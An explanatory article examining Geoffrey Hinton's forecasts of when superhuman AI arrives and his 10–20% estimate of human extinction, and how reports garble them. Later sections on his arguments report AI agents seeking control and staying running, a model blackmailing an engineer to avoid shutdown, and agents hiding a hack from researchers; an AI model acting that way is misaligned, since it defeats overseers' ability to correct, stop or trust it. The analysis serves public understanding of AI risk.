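# Geoffrey Hinton's estimates of when superhuman AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause human extinction

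## Who Hinton is and what his two numbers measure

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence. Since 2023 he has become one of the best-known people warning about its dangers, largely through two estimates. His timeline estimate is how many years he thinks remain until superhuman AI exists, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. His extinction estimate is the probability he gives that AI will kill all humans. People in the field often call such a probability "p(doom)", though they also use the term for lesser disasters.

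### His work

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, loosely modelled on the brain's neurons and synapses. It learns from examples by changing the strengths of those connections, without anyone writing rules into it. This idea was in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. Most researchers preferred to give machines explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The journalist Robert Wright, who interviewed Hinton for a small quarterly in 1983, remembers him as an obscure scientist pushing an approach well outside the mainstream (*I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, 2026).

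In the 1980s Hinton and his colleagues introduced backpropagation, which is still the standard way to train these networks. It measures the error in a network's output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each connection contributed, and adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error.

The method needed far more data and computing power than was available in the 1980s. In 2012 Hinton and two students built a network that learned to identify objects in photographs, and Google bought their company the next year, according to Smithsonian magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*. Hinton then worked half-time for Google for ten years, according to his University of Toronto biography, and left in spring 2023 to speak more freely about AI's risks.

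Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, which have many layers. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024) singled out Hinton's Boltzmann machine, a network that uses tools from statistical physics to learn the characteristic features of a dataset. It can then classify images or produce new examples like those it trained on.

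Hinton is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto. The Vector Institute, a Canadian centre for AI research, lists him as its chief scientific advisor (*Geoffrey Hinton*). His forecasts are his own. In the week he left Google, the Vector Institute (2023) said that its mission did not contradict his warnings, but called a pause on all AI research unhelpful.

### Why people ask him for numbers

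Few people know the technology's foundations as well as Hinton, and even fewer have left a senior post at a large AI company to warn about it. A number also fits in a headline more easily than a careful account of his reasons. In March 2023, while he was still at Google, CBS News asked him how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say," he replied, as Smithsonian magazine reported. Interviewers kept asking, and he later began to give figures. Governments consult him too. In November 2026 he joined European leaders at a summit on AI, which Euronews covered in *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026).

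Hinton gives his figures in interviews and talks. They are not based on a published forecasting model, so other people have no inputs or calculations to check. His exact words on each occasion and the question he was answering are therefore important.

Hinton's prizes are a reason to listen to him, but he won them for methods, not forecasts. Wright doubts that even Hinton fully foresaw in 1983 what neural networks would do with language. Predicting when a technology will reach some level of ability is a different skill from understanding how it works, and is much harder to demonstrate.

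### Four events that are easy to confuse

Reports of Hinton's views switch between forecasts of several different events. The least demanding is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Superhuman AI must outperform people at nearly all of those tasks. Hinton's terms for it include "superintelligence" and "things smarter than us". A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AGI in three years and superhuman AI in fifteen.

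Unlike either of these terms, "takeover" describes a disaster, in which AI systems gain control that people cannot take back, whether or not anyone dies. Superhuman AI could exist without a takeover, and Hinton hopes for that outcome. At a May 2023 conference, which Brown described in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Hinton said that people need a way to make sure that AI smarter than they are still does what is good for them.

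An AI takeover might lead to human extinction only later, or never. In the same talk, Hinton imagined AI keeping people around for a while to run the power stations, "but after that, maybe not". Extinction could also happen without a takeover, for example if a small group used AI to design a lethal virus.

The distinction matters because experts' warnings often appear side by side. In November 2026 Hinton shared a stage in Toronto with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a widely used method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Christiano told the audience that he saw a high risk of takeover within three years, according to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*. Christiano may be more pessimistic than Hinton, but comparing his statement with Hinton's extinction estimate can't show that, because Christiano was talking about loss of control and gave no percentage.

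### A degree of belief, not a frequency

A probability that superhuman AI will cause human extinction has to be a subjective probability, meaning that it expresses how strongly a person believes this will happen. An insurer can put a driver's chance of a crash this year at 3% by counting crashes in the records of many drivers, but nobody has records of civilisations that built superhuman AI.

On the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026, Hinton called 10% a not unreasonable figure for the chance of extinction, but added that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 relayed the exchange from Business Insider in *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%. This is compatible with his doubts about estimating the risk, because 1% is itself a confident claim, equivalent to odds of 99 to 1 that people will survive.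 Hinton seems to mean that nobody has grounds for that much confidence about a technology with no precedent.

A subjective probability can still guide action. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the Guardian in October 2026 he was not predicting anything specific but pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus if told it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't support the 10% figure itself, because the risk of a bus crash can be estimated from past crashes and there is no similar record for human extinction by AI.

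A probability of extinction is also hard to prove wrong. The usual way to test probabilities is to collect many forecasts from one person and see whether the events they rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. That doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once. Survival wouldn't refute a 10% estimate, which implies that survival is more likely, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to check. Critics can still examine the forecaster's reasoning and whether their various numbers are consistent. A timeline estimate is easier to prove wrong. If Hinton says ten years and ten years pass without superhuman AI, people will be able to see that he was wrong, provided they agree on what would have counted as superhuman AI.

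### Event, horizon and condition

People can check a forecast or compare it with another only if it specifies the event, the horizon (the period the probability covers) and any condition attached. An invented forecaster, whose figures are unrelated to Hinton's, gives a 60% chance that superhuman AI will exist by 2056 and a 90% chance that it will exist by 2126. She gives a 10% chance that superhuman AI will take over if it exists, and a 50% chance that everyone will die if it takes over. To keep the sums simple, she assumes that AI could kill everyone only through a takeover and that each step would quickly follow the previous one.

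| What she is asked to put a number on | Her answer |
|---|---|
| AI will kill all humans by 2056 | 60% × 10% × 50% = 3% |
| AI will take over by 2056 (new event) | 60% × 10% = 6% |
| AI will kill all humans by 2126 (new horizon) | 90% × 10% × 50% = 4.5% |
| If superhuman AI exists by 2056, it will kill all humans by then (new condition) | 10% × 50% = 5% |

Her beliefs are the same in every row. If a newspaper printed "expert sees 3% risk from AI" one month and "expert sees 6% risk from AI" the next, it would be quoting her accurately both times, but its readers would think she had become twice as worried.

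Spoken estimates seldom specify a number, an event and a horizon together. Christiano's warning had an event and a horizon but no number. Hinton's extinction estimate, as Constantin gave it, has a number and an event, but its horizon is "the coming decades", which could mean twenty years or sixty. In the *Newsnight* interview, Hinton was broadly agreeing with Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Hinton's own sentence, as 凤凰网科技 reported it, gives no period, so it is unclear whether he meant to endorse Coxon's ten years.

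Speakers leave out the condition "if superhuman AI arrives" more often than any other part of the estimate. Someone who thinks its arrival is nearly certain has little reason to mention the condition, because it hardly changes the figure. For someone who thinks arrival is 50% likely, including the condition doubles the figure.

### Own judgement and adjusted judgement

A forecast with all three parts can still mean two things, depending on how the speaker treats other people's opinions. Suppose a researcher studies the evidence and arrives at 60%, which is her own judgement. She then notices that colleagues who know the subject equally well average 10%. They may have seen something she missed, so she gives their view the same weight as hers and reports an adjusted judgement of 35%.

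There is a good case for adjusting an estimate toward other people's, because different people make different mistakes and averaging tends to cancel some of them out. The adjusted figure is often the better guide for someone who has to act on a forecast.

The adjusted figure is a worse guide to what the researcher herself makes of the evidence. Her 35% could fall to 30% because her colleagues became more optimistic, even if she had learned nothing new about AI. Adjusted figures can also make a survey misleading. If every expert has already moved towards the others, their answers will cluster, and the agreement will look like independent confirmation when much of it is the same opinions counted again.

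Hinton has given both adjusted and unadjusted estimates, and his well-known 10–20% is adjusted. A speaker may give either figure in good faith, but unless they say which it is, a listener who hears one and later hears the other will think the speaker has changed their mind.

In 2023 Hinton cut his estimate of the time until superhuman AI arrives from 30–50 years to 5–20 years, and in 2026 he cut it to ten years or less. In March 2023 he refused to give a number for the likelihood of human extinction, but since 2024 news reports have quoted his estimate of 10–20%.

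## How his timeline fell from 30–50 years to ten or less

Hinton made one large change to his timeline estimate in the spring of 2023 and a smaller one over the next three years. This is hard to see from the figures alone, because he was sometimes estimating when superhuman AI would arrive and sometimes when AGI or a narrower skill would. The figures in the last column of the table are counted forward from the year he spoke.

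| Date | Occasion | Estimate | Event | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late March 2023 | CBS Mornings | 20 years or less, down from 20–50 | General-purpose AI | By 2043 |
| 1 May 2023 | New York Times | "30 to 50 years or even longer", a view he had dropped | AI smarter than people | 2053–2073 or later |
| Early May 2023 | Post on Twitter | 5–20 years, without much confidence | AI smarter than people | 2028–2043 |
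| Early 2024 | Romanes Lecture, Oxford | Probability of 0.5 within 20 years | AI smarter than people | Even odds by 2044 |
| April 2025 | CBS Saturday Morning | Ten years or less | AGI | By 2035 |
| May 2026 | Sana AI Summit, New York | Within a decade | AI better than the best mathematicians | By 2036 |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC Newsnight | Perhaps ten years, or even less | Probably AI smarter than people | By 2036 |
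| November 2026 | Remarks before the Dublin summit | Perhaps within ten years | AI smarter than people | By 2036 |

### Which event each figure belongs to

In an interview that CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* dates to late March 2023, Hinton reportedly said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI (AGI) in 20–50 years and now thought it might take 20 or less. His New York Times interview, published on 1 May, concerned a higher bar, AI that gets smarter than people. He had thought this was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as The Decoder (2023) quoted him, but no longer did. Within days he gave a new estimate on Twitter of 5–20 years, without much confidence.

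In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in early 2024, Hinton put the chance of AI getting smarter than people within 20 years at 50%. This was, if anything, slightly longer than his earlier estimate of 5–20 years, which suggests that superhuman AI will more likely than not exist by 2043, whereas the new estimate leaves a 50% chance that it arrives after 2044 or never. Analytics India Magazine's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* presented the new estimate as a further cut.

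By April 2025 Hinton thought AI had developed faster than he had expected. He told CBS that AGI could arrive in ten years or less (Nolan, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He later gave the same estimate for superhuman AI, which is a higher bar than AGI.

In New York in May 2026, Hinton predicted that AI would outdo the world's best mathematicians within a decade, but he allowed longer, perhaps 20 years, for it to match Einstein (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). Such an AI would be at or near the level of superhuman AI, so less than four months before *Newsnight* he was still using a 20-year window for something close to it.

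On *Newsnight*, where he also called a 10% chance of extinction not unreasonable, Hinton said he had once thought it was 30–50 years away, then 10–20, and now perhaps ten or even less, while other people expected it much sooner. It is unclear what he meant by "it". The presenter had asked him about AI killing all humans within a decade, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton's AI warning* (2026). The Chinese report of the interview, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), introduces the three figures as the shrinking window in which a catastrophe could happen.

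Hinton was probably estimating when superhuman AI would arrive. His starting figure of 30–50 years is the one he gave the New York Times for AI getting smarter than people, and two months after *Newsnight* he again said "ten years" and specified that he meant the arrival of such AI. The reporter understandably linked his estimate to catastrophe, since Hinton thinks the danger comes mainly from AI that is smarter than people, but the two events need not happen at the same time.

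Hinton also recalled the middle estimate in his 2023 post as 10–20 years, but the post gave 5–20. The recalled range makes it seem that he abandoned his earlier estimate when he moved to "ten or less". In fact, the new figure covers the nearer part of the original range. He may have been recalling a later estimate or misremembering.

### The calendar arithmetic

In 2023, Hinton replaced his earlier forecast of 30 to 50 years with one of 5 to 20 years. Counted from 2023, the old forecast gives 2053–2073 and the new one gives 2028–2043, so the new range ends ten years before the old one begins. The count for the old forecast should perhaps start a few years before 2023, since Hinton was describing a view he had held earlier.

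Ten years or less from 2026 means by 2036, which narrows Hinton's 2023 range but stays within it. "Or less" could include 2027, a year before that range begins, but he didn't name a date that early.

Hinton's estimate also changed less between 2023 and 2026 than the drop from 20 years to 10 suggests. His 2023 range of 5–20 years would have become 2–17 years by 2026 just because three years had passed. He lowered the upper end to ten, so seven years of the ten-year drop reflect a change of mind.

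### Why he changed his mind in 2023

Hinton's explanation begins with a difference between digital computers and brains. A neural network's knowledge consists of its connection strengths, which are numbers that an engineer can copy onto a thousand computers. Every copy will work the same way. Each copy studies different data and calculates how its connections should change. The computers average the thousand sets of changes and apply the result to every copy, so each one benefits from what all the others studied. In a day, a thousand copies can study as much data as one copy could in almost three years.

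People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. A teacher has to put what she knows into words, and the pupil has to rebuild it from them. Brown reported that Hinton gave the example of teaching quantum mechanics, which he called "a long, painful process."

English text carries about one bit of information per letter, so a twenty-word sentence carries around a hundred bits. Copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange a trillion numbers each time they average their changes. If each number carried only one useful bit, a person speaking a sentence every five seconds would need about 1,600 years to convey as much. Many of the numbers are redundant, so this rough calculation overstates the difference, but the difference would still be huge after a generous correction.

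This is a good argument that digital systems can eventually surpass people, but it is a poor guide to when they will. Engineers could already copy a network's connection strengths in the 1980s, when nobody needed to worry about superhuman AI.

Hinton also argues that chatbots store far more knowledge per connection than the human brain does. On the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he put the brain at about 100 trillion connections and the biggest chatbots at just 1 trillion, according to Fortune (2023). He told the May 2023 conference that chatbots hold a thousand times as much knowledge as a person. Together, these figures imply 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection. In the Romanes Lecture, he said GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had thousands of times more knowledge than a person in about 2% of the connections.

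Hinton's "thousand" is somewhat doubtful because knowledge has no standard unit. The figure reflects his impression of GPT-4's breadth, since the model could answer questions on far more subjects than any one person. Comparing the model's connections with the brain's is also imprecise, because much of the brain's wiring serves sight, movement and running the body, and a synapse is more complicated than the single number that represents a connection in the model.

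Hinton argues that a model with one trillion connections already holds more knowledge than a brain with 100 trillion. If he is right, 100 trillion is not a meaningful threshold for AI. The largest models would reach it around 2030 if they doubled their connections every year from 2023, but that date would not be an estimate of when superhuman AI will arrive.

For decades, Hinton had assumed that the brain had a better way of learning than backpropagation, and that making models more like brains would improve them. He concluded from the same comparison that backpropagation may be the better method if it packs much more knowledge into each connection. Analytics India Magazine quoted him as saying that he "suddenly came to believe" that the digital models of the day might already be as good as brains or very close, and would become much better.

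The evidence could also mean that backpropagation is better at squeezing a lot of data into few connections, while the brain is better at learning from a few examples. Superhuman AI might need both abilities. A brain has a vast number of connections and little experience for them to learn from. A 70-year life lasts about 2.2 billion seconds, which leaves some 45,000 connections for every second lived. A large language model has far fewer connections and trains on trillions of words, thousands of times more than anyone hears or reads.

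Even so, this change of mind probably did the most to bring his date forward. While Hinton believed the brain had a better method, superhuman AI seemed to depend on someone discovering it, which could easily take fifty years. Once he thought the existing method was good enough, most of the remaining work was building bigger models, which companies were already doing. The Decoder reported his view that deep learning alone, scaled up far enough, could reproduce the full range of human intelligence. It also reported that Yann LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought general AI would need a fundamentally different design. If they are right, general AI still depends on a discovery, and Hinton's old timeline looks more reasonable.

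None of these arguments produces the numbers 5 and 20. The only one of his 2023 arguments with a unit of time in it is an extrapolation. He told the New York Times to compare AI five years earlier with AI now, then "take the difference and propagate it forwards". One more step of five years ends in 2028 and four steps end in 2043, which happen to be the two ends of his range. That may be a coincidence. In any case, equal periods need not bring equal progress, and nobody knows how many such steps it takes to get past people. Hinton's sense of pace has failed him before, on radiology, where he admits to having been out by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*

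### What had changed by 2026

凤凰网 pointed out that Hinton didn't explain on *Newsnight* why he had shortened his estimate to ten years or less. The best clue is his talk in New York that May, where he argued that language models can get "hugely smarter without a lot more data", which would remove one of the main limits on their growth.

His model for this was mathematics, where an AI can propose a conjecture, test it and learn from the failure. The Go-playing program AlphaGo improved in a similar way. It first imitated expert players, then overtook them by learning from games it generated itself. On the morning of the talk, Hinton was delighted to hear that an AI had proved a theorem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it.

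Hinton thinks language models can do something similar with ordinary reasoning. If a model reasons from claims it accepts to a conclusion that contradicts another claim it accepts, it has an error to correct, and nobody has had to supply new text.

A contradiction among a model's beliefs shows that at least one is false, but not which. In mathematics, a proof can settle the question. In medicine or politics, settling it may require waiting for an experiment or an election, and in the meantime the model may change a true belief instead of the false one. Hinton's argument therefore supports a short timeline for mathematics better than it supports one for nearly all intellectual tasks. That fits his separate forecasts in New York of ten years for mathematicians and 20 for Einstein.

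He has also seen AI speed up his own work. In a podcast interview on 6 October 2026, he said he had discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, which designed the experiments, ran the code and returned results within minutes. This work used to take a week, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). If AI speeds up AI research in the same way, progress could accelerate, and forecasts based on past progress would put superhuman AI too late. But one researcher's experience can't show how large the effect is, and Hinton still chose the problem and judged what the results meant.

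### One year to act, ten years to arrive

Hinton also mentioned much shorter periods that autumn, but those were deadlines for action. After a closed briefing for US senators on 16 September 2026, he told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures, according to *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). In the October podcast, he thought perhaps one or two years remained to prepare regulation, safety tests and society at large. 虎嗅网 added the condition that models keep improving quickly and AI begins helping to develop its successors.

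Preparations for superhuman AI have to start early enough to finish before it arrives. Hinton wants something like the American system for approving drugs, in which companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it. Suppose, for illustration, that writing such a law and building an agency to enforce it would take five years. To be ready for superhuman AI in 2036, Congress would need to start by 2031. To be ready by 2028, the early end of Hinton's 2023 range, it would have needed to start in 2023.

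Hinton can tell Congress that it has a year to act without expecting superhuman AI in 2027. He only has to take seriously the "or less" in his estimate of "ten years or less". But a deadline is harder to check than a forecast, because if Congress does nothing by September 2027 and no disaster follows, Hinton could still maintain that the best chance to prevent one had passed.

### How ten years became three

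In November 2026 newspapers linked Hinton's name to a still shorter figure, which came from Paul Christiano. Christiano was the lecturer at a series of public talks that Hinton hosted in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, according to the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. He opened by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, then gave odds that many reports left out. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that takeover in that period is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

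Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after. He did not say that everyone would.

Christiano also put the risk of takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). This is compatible with a 50% risk over three years. The second and third years would need a combined risk of about 44%, and Christiano said that much of the danger lay further out.

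Hinton then went to Dublin, where he and Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral briefed European leaders at the EU's first AI summit on 13 November (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*). The day before, the Telegraph ran a story that appears to have said he would warn ministers that AI could kill within three years. The Danish tabloid B.T. picked it up, and *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) quoted Hinton as saying that he had been telling people AI would get smarter than us, perhaps within ten years. He then heard at Christiano's lectures that it might happen within 18 months, which he found frightening.

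Hinton's own figure in that remark is still ten years. The 18 months are Christiano's, and Hinton was reporting how they had alarmed him. Yet B.T.'s headline had the Nobel laureate warning that AI "will kill us in three years". In Pakistan, Daily The Patriot's *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026) also named Hinton as the scientist behind the warning. Christiano had given even odds of a takeover if development continued at full speed. Both outlets credited the figure to Hinton and changed takeover into extinction, and B.T. also dropped the uncertainty. Burne (2026) was more careful in the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, which kept the condition that people fail to control AI and gave no date in the headline.

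Christiano may still lead Hinton to shorten his estimate. Field reported that Hinton conceded in Toronto that superhuman AI is closer than he had ever believed, but she gave no new figure from him. Eighteen months from November 2026 is May 2028, just inside the range Hinton gave in 2023.

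## Where the 10–20% extinction estimate comes from and what it means

Hinton's timeline has shortened since 2024, but his best-known estimate of the danger has stayed at 10–20%. At different times, Hinton, his interviewers and reporters have used that range for the chance of human extinction, an AI takeover, a catastrophe or the collapse of society.

### From a joke to a range

When CBS asked Hinton in March 2023 to estimate the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and placed it between "naught percent and 100 percent". The exchange appears in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, an online post that restores the context news articles had cut. Hinton added that sensible people would try to develop AI so that it didn't wipe them out, but that the political system "needs everybody to be sensible".

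Later that year, he put the chance of AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity at about 10%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The article doesn't mention the occasion, so it is hard to tell whether he meant extinction or something less.

By June 2024 Hinton was using the range of 10–20%, which he explained in a question session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the AI risk book If Anyone Builds It, quotes his own estimate of the existential threat as "more than 50 percent". In the same answer, Hinton said that he didn't usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. The range of 10–20% was his attempt to allow for "the opinions of everybody I know".

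### What the higher figure does to the headline number

The 10–20% is therefore Hinton's own estimate adjusted towards other people's, and the adjustment was large. If his own figure was 50% and the people he had in mind averaged 5%, for example, he would have to give his own view one-ninth of the weight to arrive at 10%, or one-third to arrive at 20%.

The result also depends on whom he knows. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, puts the risk near zero. Hinton told METR that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, was 99.999% sure of it. *If Anyone Builds It* calls that figure an exaggeration. Averaging it with LeCun's would give about 50%. Hinton must have known more optimists than pessimists, or trusted the optimists more, to end up at 10–20%.

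Hinton's explanation for the figure above 50% gives little reason to think that it is his real estimate and that he lowers it for the public. He told METR that he tends to be slightly depressive and that "we haven't got a clue, so 50% is a good number". This is an old way of reasoning under ignorance, which gives each possible outcome an equal chance.

But the answer depends on how the person divides up the outcomes. If the outcomes are extinction and survival, each gets 50%. The person could just as well list three: superhuman AI never arrives, it arrives and lives alongside people, or it arrives and kills them. Extinction then gets 33% on the same evidence.

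Hinton, a self-described pessimist, chose the higher figure mostly because he didn't know the odds, then lowered it to account for what his acquaintances think. Neither figure comes from a calculation about AI. Because of the adjustment, the lower one understates how worried Hinton himself was in 2024.

### Was the *Today* answer an increase?

The range became well known six months later, in late December 2024, when BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one-in-ten chance of an AI apocalypse. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he replied, according to NDTV. Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor and the programme's guest editor, remarked that Hinton's estimate was going up. "If anything," said Hinton, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

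Hinton probably hadn't raised his estimate, although NDTV presented this as an increase on his earlier 10% and other outlets ran similar headlines. He had given METR the same range in June, and he began his answer to the BBC by denying that he had changed his mind. With "if anything," he conceded only that the risk was more likely to have gone up than down. He may have become more worried between 2023 and June 2024, but even then he moved only from 10% to a range that starts at 10%.

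NDTV also reported that the estimate covered the next three decades. Its quotes from Hinton don't mention a period, so the 30 years probably came from the question he was asked or from journalists. The period was still being attached to the estimate in June 2026, when Lichtenberg wrote that Hinton saw a 10–20% chance of extinction within 30 years. His article was about a talk in New York and doesn't quote Hinton giving that estimate.

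### One range, several events

The table sets out Hinton's reported estimates with the event and the horizon attached to each.

| Date | Occasion | Figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unnamed | About 10% | Catastrophe | None |
| June 2024 | METR question session | 10–20%; over 50% on his own judgement | Existential threat | None |
| December 2024 | BBC Radio 4 *Today* | 10–20% | Extinction, in news reports | 30 years, in news reports |
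| April 2025 | CBS Saturday Morning | 10–20% | Takeover | None |
| July 2025 | AI for Good summit | About 20% | Catastrophe, then everyone's death | 20 years, from the interviewer |
| December 2025 | CNN State of the Union | 10–20% | Takeover | None |
| 12 August 2026 | CNN | 10–20% | "Doom" or societal collapse, in news reports | None |
| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% | Extinction | Ten years in the question; perhaps ten or fewer in his answer |
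| October 2026 | The Guardian | 10–20% | Extinction | The coming decades |

Hinton was clearest about what he was estimating in his April 2025 CBS interview. He described AI becoming much smarter than people and then taking control away from them, and gave a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over", according to Nolan. This is the chance that both steps happen, not the chance of a takeover if superhuman AI arrives. He called the figure a "wild guess" and was confident only that the true probability lay above 1% and below 99%. He also spoke of takeover on CNN that December, in an interview available as Sozai's *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*.

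At the AI for Good summit in July 2025, Hinton accepted a probability of about 20% for two different outcomes. The interviewer, Nicholas Thompson, asked whether Hinton saw roughly a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe for humanity within two decades. "More or less, yes," Hinton answered, and called all such numbers gut feelings. Thompson had supplied the percentage and the period. He then turned to Hinton's comparison of AI with a tiger cub that may turn on its owner. According to the Digital Watch transcript, the two men settled on a 20% chance that the tiger devours everyone, as opposed to a certainty that it devours 20% of people. This outcome is narrower than the first, since a catastrophe need not kill everybody.

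Descriptions of Hinton's estimate kept shifting after he spoke to CNN in August 2026. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) listed his 10–20% as a p(doom), a label that can also cover the collapse of civilisation. The article quoted him as saying that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Two weeks later, in a report on a podcast interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Axios' *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) described the estimate as a chance of societal collapse, which could leave billions of survivors.

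These differences matter because the events can't all have the same probability unless one nearly always leads to another. If AI can kill everyone only after taking over, extinction is at most as likely as takeover. Hinton's range allows the two probabilities to differ. If takeover had a 20% chance and extinction 10%, a takeover would have a 50% chance of killing everyone. If he means the same number for both, he implies that a takeover would always kill everyone.

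Hinton probably has one broad disaster in mind and doesn't separate its stages. Forecasters who do separate them get very different numbers. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future for good in that time.

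### *Newsnight* and the ten-year horizon

The ten years in the *Newsnight* question came from an exchange among Anthropic's staff. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the company and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". His post, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), gave no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to Fortune (2026).

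News coverage soon combined the two men's statements. In its account of Hinton's *Newsnight* interview the next day, 凤凰网 attributed the figure of more than 10% within ten years to Coxon and said the presenter was surprised that Hinton broadly agreed.

Hinton agreed with Hubinger only loosely. When he called 10% not unreasonable and 1% silly, he was judging which estimates are defensible, and he could have said the same if his own estimate were 10%, 20% or 50%. He also gave a period of perhaps ten years or even less, which 凤凰网 presented as the time within which such a disaster could happen. If that is what he meant, his horizon was as short as Hubinger's. If he meant the arrival of superhuman AI, as his other forecasts suggest, he gave no period for extinction. In October he gave the Guardian an estimate of 10–20% over a longer period, the coming decades.

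### Why he thinks AI could end humanity

Hinton's first argument is that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The only example he gives is a baby controlling its mother. He told *Today* that this took a lot of evolution, and that next to superhuman AI "we'll be three-year-olds".

The argument gives good reason to ask anyone who expects people to stay in charge of something far cleverer than they are to explain what would keep them there. But its examples all come from nature, where the weaker side never got to design the stronger one. Engineers shape an AI's behaviour through training, though imperfectly. Hinton's own picture of a good future has people as a dim chief executive and AI as a brilliant assistant who is happy to serve. If that is possible, a gap in intelligence isn't enough to cause a takeover, and the outcome depends on the AI's goals.

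Second, Hinton expects AI agents to work out for themselves that they should gain control and stay running, without anybody building in an instinct for either. An agent is a system that acts on its own to reach a goal, which it has to break into smaller ones. At the AI for Good summit, Hinton gave the example of someone travelling from Switzerland to North America, who first has to get to an airport. Some subgoals help with almost any task. More power makes other goals easier to achieve, and an agent that someone has switched off can't achieve any.

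Ma reported an example that he gave the Atlantic in September 2026. Someone asks an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent agent concludes that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one realises that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world, and that they didn't mean for it to kill them.

The example partly undercuts the fear it illustrates, because the smarter AI makes fewer mistakes of this kind. Hinton replies that understanding what people want is different from caring about it. He said current systems mainly care about achieving whatever goal they have, and even a benevolent one might often take control from people because "that's the way to get stuff done". This argument supports takeover more strongly than extinction, since an AI that wants people out of its way has a reason to overrule them but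 needs a further reason to kill them all.

There is now some evidence of the behaviour Hinton predicts. He points to a language model that tried to blackmail the engineer who was going to turn it off. He also cites an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by hundreds of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The agents had instructions to exploit a software flaw. They worked out how to collaborate and conspired to hide from the researchers what they had done.

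The blackmail is harder to interpret than the hack. Hinton said the model learned the tactic from internet text, which is full of stories about blackmail. It may have been imitating those stories more than reasoning about its survival, although the threat to the engineer would be the same either way. Both cases show that an agent can pursue a goal by means its makers didn't want, but not how often a far more capable system would do so or whether people would stop it in time. According to Axios, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that AI systems at the time were not capable of causing humanity to lose control.

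Hinton also worries about people misusing AI. He fears that a leader such as Vladimir Putin could give an AI a destructive goal, and on *Newsnight* he mentioned cyberattacks and lethal viruses. He wants companies that make custom biological sequences to screen orders for dangerous ones. Misuse could cause a disaster sooner than an AI takeover because it doesn't require an AI to escape human control, and it may not require a superhuman one. It is a better reason to expect many deaths than to expect extinction, since a virus would have to reach every isolated community on Earth to kill everyone. The takeover estimate he gave CBS doesn't include misuse, and he hasn't said how much of his extinction estimate comes from it.

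### Why the arguments don't give a percentage

To turn these arguments into a number, Hinton would have to estimate how likely each step is, assuming the earlier steps have happened. For AI's own goals to lead to extinction, superhuman AI has to arrive within the period the estimate covers, it has to seek control, people have to fail to stop it, and it then has to kill everyone.

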